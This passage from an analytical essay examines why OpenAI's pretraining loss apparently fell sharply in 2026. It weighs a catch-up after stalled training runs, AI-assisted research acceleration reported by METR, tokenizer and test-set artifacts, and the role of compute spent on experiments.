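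The slow years are just as odd. Under the 2020 law, compute growth of 4.1-fold a year would have lowered OpenAI's loss by about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the actual rate. The loss would have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to 0.80 after three years and 0.75 after four. OpenAI's models were still at about 0.90 after three years, but its internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. By this rough estimate, OpenAI fell well behind the law and then caught up within a year. The close match at the end is partly luck, because the calculation ignores better methods and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it used.

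### Ideas, larger runs and AI researchers

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, thinks the break was a catch-up. The post points out that the break coincides with a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. It adds that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up its pretraining during the two years before.

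On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements, but no successful large run used them. Once the company solved its training problems, it put all the improvements into one model. OpenAI also had compute that it had not been able to use well, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months, and gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for such a run.

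gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. It has the advantage of explaining the slow years as well as the fast ones. It also gives ideas and scale different roles: two years of ideas determined how far the loss could fall, and a working large run determined when.

AI systems may now be doing enough AI research to speed it up. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

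Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. Nobody attributed that to AI assistance, because the coding agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a further speed-up to the one from reasoning, the frontier should now be advancing at about four times its original rate, and it isn't. nostalgebraist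 therefore suspects that both companies had the same single speed-up, from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's came later.

This is a serious objection to METR's reading of the capability scores, but it can't explain the break in OpenAI's loss, since OpenAI measures the loss before reinforcement learning begins. Techkoll, citing an update to METR's analysis, reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests the difference is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's explanation well, because a company that never stalled would have less to catch up on.

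AI assistance may still have contributed at OpenAI. If it doubled the pace of research there, as METR estimates for Anthropic, and the loss fell in proportion, a factor of about 3.5 would remain unexplained. OpenAI's return to training large models after a stall is a more likely explanation for most of the change, and AI assistance may explain some of the rest.

OpenAI plotted its losses against time. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would help greatly to settle the matter. If the models of 2026 lay on the same line as the earlier ones, the change would have come from scale, and if they lay well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods. The chart would not separate improvements in method found by people from those found by AI systems, because the vertical gap would combine them.

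### How real the break is

Some of the break may come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer in 2024. That change can make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, though it can't have caused a break in 2026. If it made tokens 5% longer, a correction would add about 0.04 nats to the fall before 2026, which totals only 0.07 nats on METR's line. The new rate would then be about four times the old one instead of seven.

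OpenAI's small test set also makes each loss less certain. This again matters most for the slow years, when the models differed by only a few hundredths of a nat. This uncertainty seems less likely to have produced a steady fall of more than a tenth of a nat.

Toby Ord has a more troubling suspicion, that the share of code in training data has grown, which would make that data more like the test text. Raschka cites deciding how much code to include as typical of the "fairly boring work" that will bring some of the future gains in pretraining. Adding code would make a model better at predicting OpenAI's codebase, and probably better at programming, without improving everything else as much. Anthropic measured its own curve on different text, and that curve also steepens in 2026, which is some evidence that the steepening is not purely an artifact.

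The other reason for doubt is that capability scores sped up much earlier than OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. They think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as for reasoning through a problem or trying again. According to Techkoll, they write that the balance between this skill and a low pretraining loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Either can raise a model's score, and both indexes let a model use as many tokens as it needs.

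Suppose, for illustration, that the index rose by 14 points a year throughout. Before 2026, lower loss might have contributed 2 points a year and better use of tokens 12. Afterwards, they might have contributed 9 and 5. The loss trend would then break sharply while the index kept rising at the same rate. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation in a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It requires gains from token use to have slowed just as gains from lower loss sped up.

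One older result fits the idea that token use matters. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception, a programming test called WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so it has less chance to benefit from extra tokens. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

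### Buying ideas with compute

Money sets the pace through more than training compute. Sam McCandlish, who worked on the 2020 law and later co-founded Anthropic, disclosed the figure of 10²⁶ FLOPs on the same day Kaplan published Anthropic's losses. Faisal reports that, by this account, better methods have outpaced the growth of compute, and outsiders have long overestimated what the largest models cost to train.

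A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost about $190 million at the rental price used above. Anthropic spent about fifty times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Several final runs, even with a lot of reinforcement learning, would account for less than half of that. Much of the rest probably went to experiments, which agrees with the estimates that Lourie and colleagues cite.

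If ideas set the pace, a company that raises money to scale is also funding its search for ideas, because compute limits how many it can try. The 2022 revision came from such a search, in which DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find how to divide compute between model size and training data. The 2020 law also lets researchers judge a new method by whether it lowers the loss curve for small models, although Gundlach and colleagues show that this test undervalues methods whose benefits grow with scale.

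AI systems could make this kind of search much faster, though they would use even more compute for experiments. Patel and Han report an observation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data seem like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

Davidson considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research and the supply of compute hardly grows. Ideas that help only at larger compute budgets would then contribute less than they have in the past, but he expects this to slow progress only slightly. Checking this would require companies to publish how much compute their new methods save at a fixed budget, as well as how much they save in each year's larger models.
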